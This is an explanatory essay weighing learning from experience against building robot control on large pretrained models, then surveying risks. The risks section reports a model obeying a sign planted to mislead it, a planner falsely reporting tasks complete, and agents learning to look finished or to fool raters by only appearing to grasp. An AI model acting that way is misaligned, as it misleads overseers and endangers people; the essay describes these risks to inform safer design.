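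In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people will not lead to superhuman ability in many important fields. They object in particular to rewards from human raters, because a rater who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject an unusual one that would have tasted better. They want agents to learn from consequences, such as whether people liked the cake, and to keep learning over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Sutton compares such learning to an infant exploring its toys, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

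Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, is among those who think large pretrained models will be the base for controlling machines of every kind. She says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that her aim is to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". The argument is that a robot in a home will encounter objects and requests that no designer put in a simulator. A model trained on much of the internet has already learned that a watering can holds water and that fruit belongs with other fruit.

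The game results support Silver and Sutton's argument. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the programs that had learned from people, and so far no general language model has matched such specialist programs. But Silver and Sutton concede that these methods did not carry over from simulators with clear rewards to the open-ended real world. Their leading recent example, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It therefore supports adding experience to a pretrained model rather than doing without pretraining.

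The strongest evidence against Parada's view comes from fast control. Gigaflow's driver, the racing drone Swift and the table tennis robot Ace all use small networks with no training on text, and a model that takes seconds to answer could not replace them. However, a large model can help train a small one without running on the machine. Waymo trains its onboard networks to imitate much larger ones, so a good deal of a car's driving ability could come from pretraining even if no language model steers it.

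The disagreement is therefore mostly about proportions. To settle it for a given robot, researchers would need to train one policy from random parameters and another from a pretrained model, giving both the same practice and computing budget. Comparisons between published systems rarely do this. Kadam and Parsa describe SimVLA, a model with half a billion parameters that matched far larger ones when its designers used a careful, standard training procedure. This suggests that some apparent gains from size or design came from the training procedure.

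### Risks that cross over

If a language model connected to a machine misreads an instruction, the machine makes the wrong movement. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, Astra was supposed to take a bowl out of a drawer but picked up a different one from the top of the cabinet. In a home, the same kind of mistake could mean picking up the wrong medicine bottle. A model that reads text in images may also obey a sign that someone put up to mislead it, an attack that a policy without language does not face.

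Understanding the request doesn't guarantee safety either. On the real robot, Astra was supposed to swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf, and in one attempt it knocked the shelf over. The controller checked whether the arm could make each movement, but not whether it would hit something on the way. An engineer can add a collision check, as with any other policy, but the check only covers objects that the sensors detect.

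A language model can also wrongly report that a job is finished. In the simulated tests, a program checked the true state of the objects, but a robot in a kitchen has only its cameras. A planner that misjudges progress may start the next step while the stove is still on. If the same kind of model supplies the reward during practice, as in SIMA 2, the robot may learn to make a job look finished without finishing it. The simulated hand learned to fool human raters in the same way, by only appearing to grasp an object.

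Good benchmark scores may hide such problems. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene, much as the CoinRun agents failed when the coin moved.

Finally, a shared base model can spread a fault beyond one company's fleet. If ten manufacturers build robots on the same model, all of their robots may misread the same warning label. A manufacturer that reaches the model over the internet also depends on the model's provider, which may replace the model with a new version. The robot's own software would be unchanged, but the manufacturer would have to repeat its tests to find out whether the robot still stops for a child.
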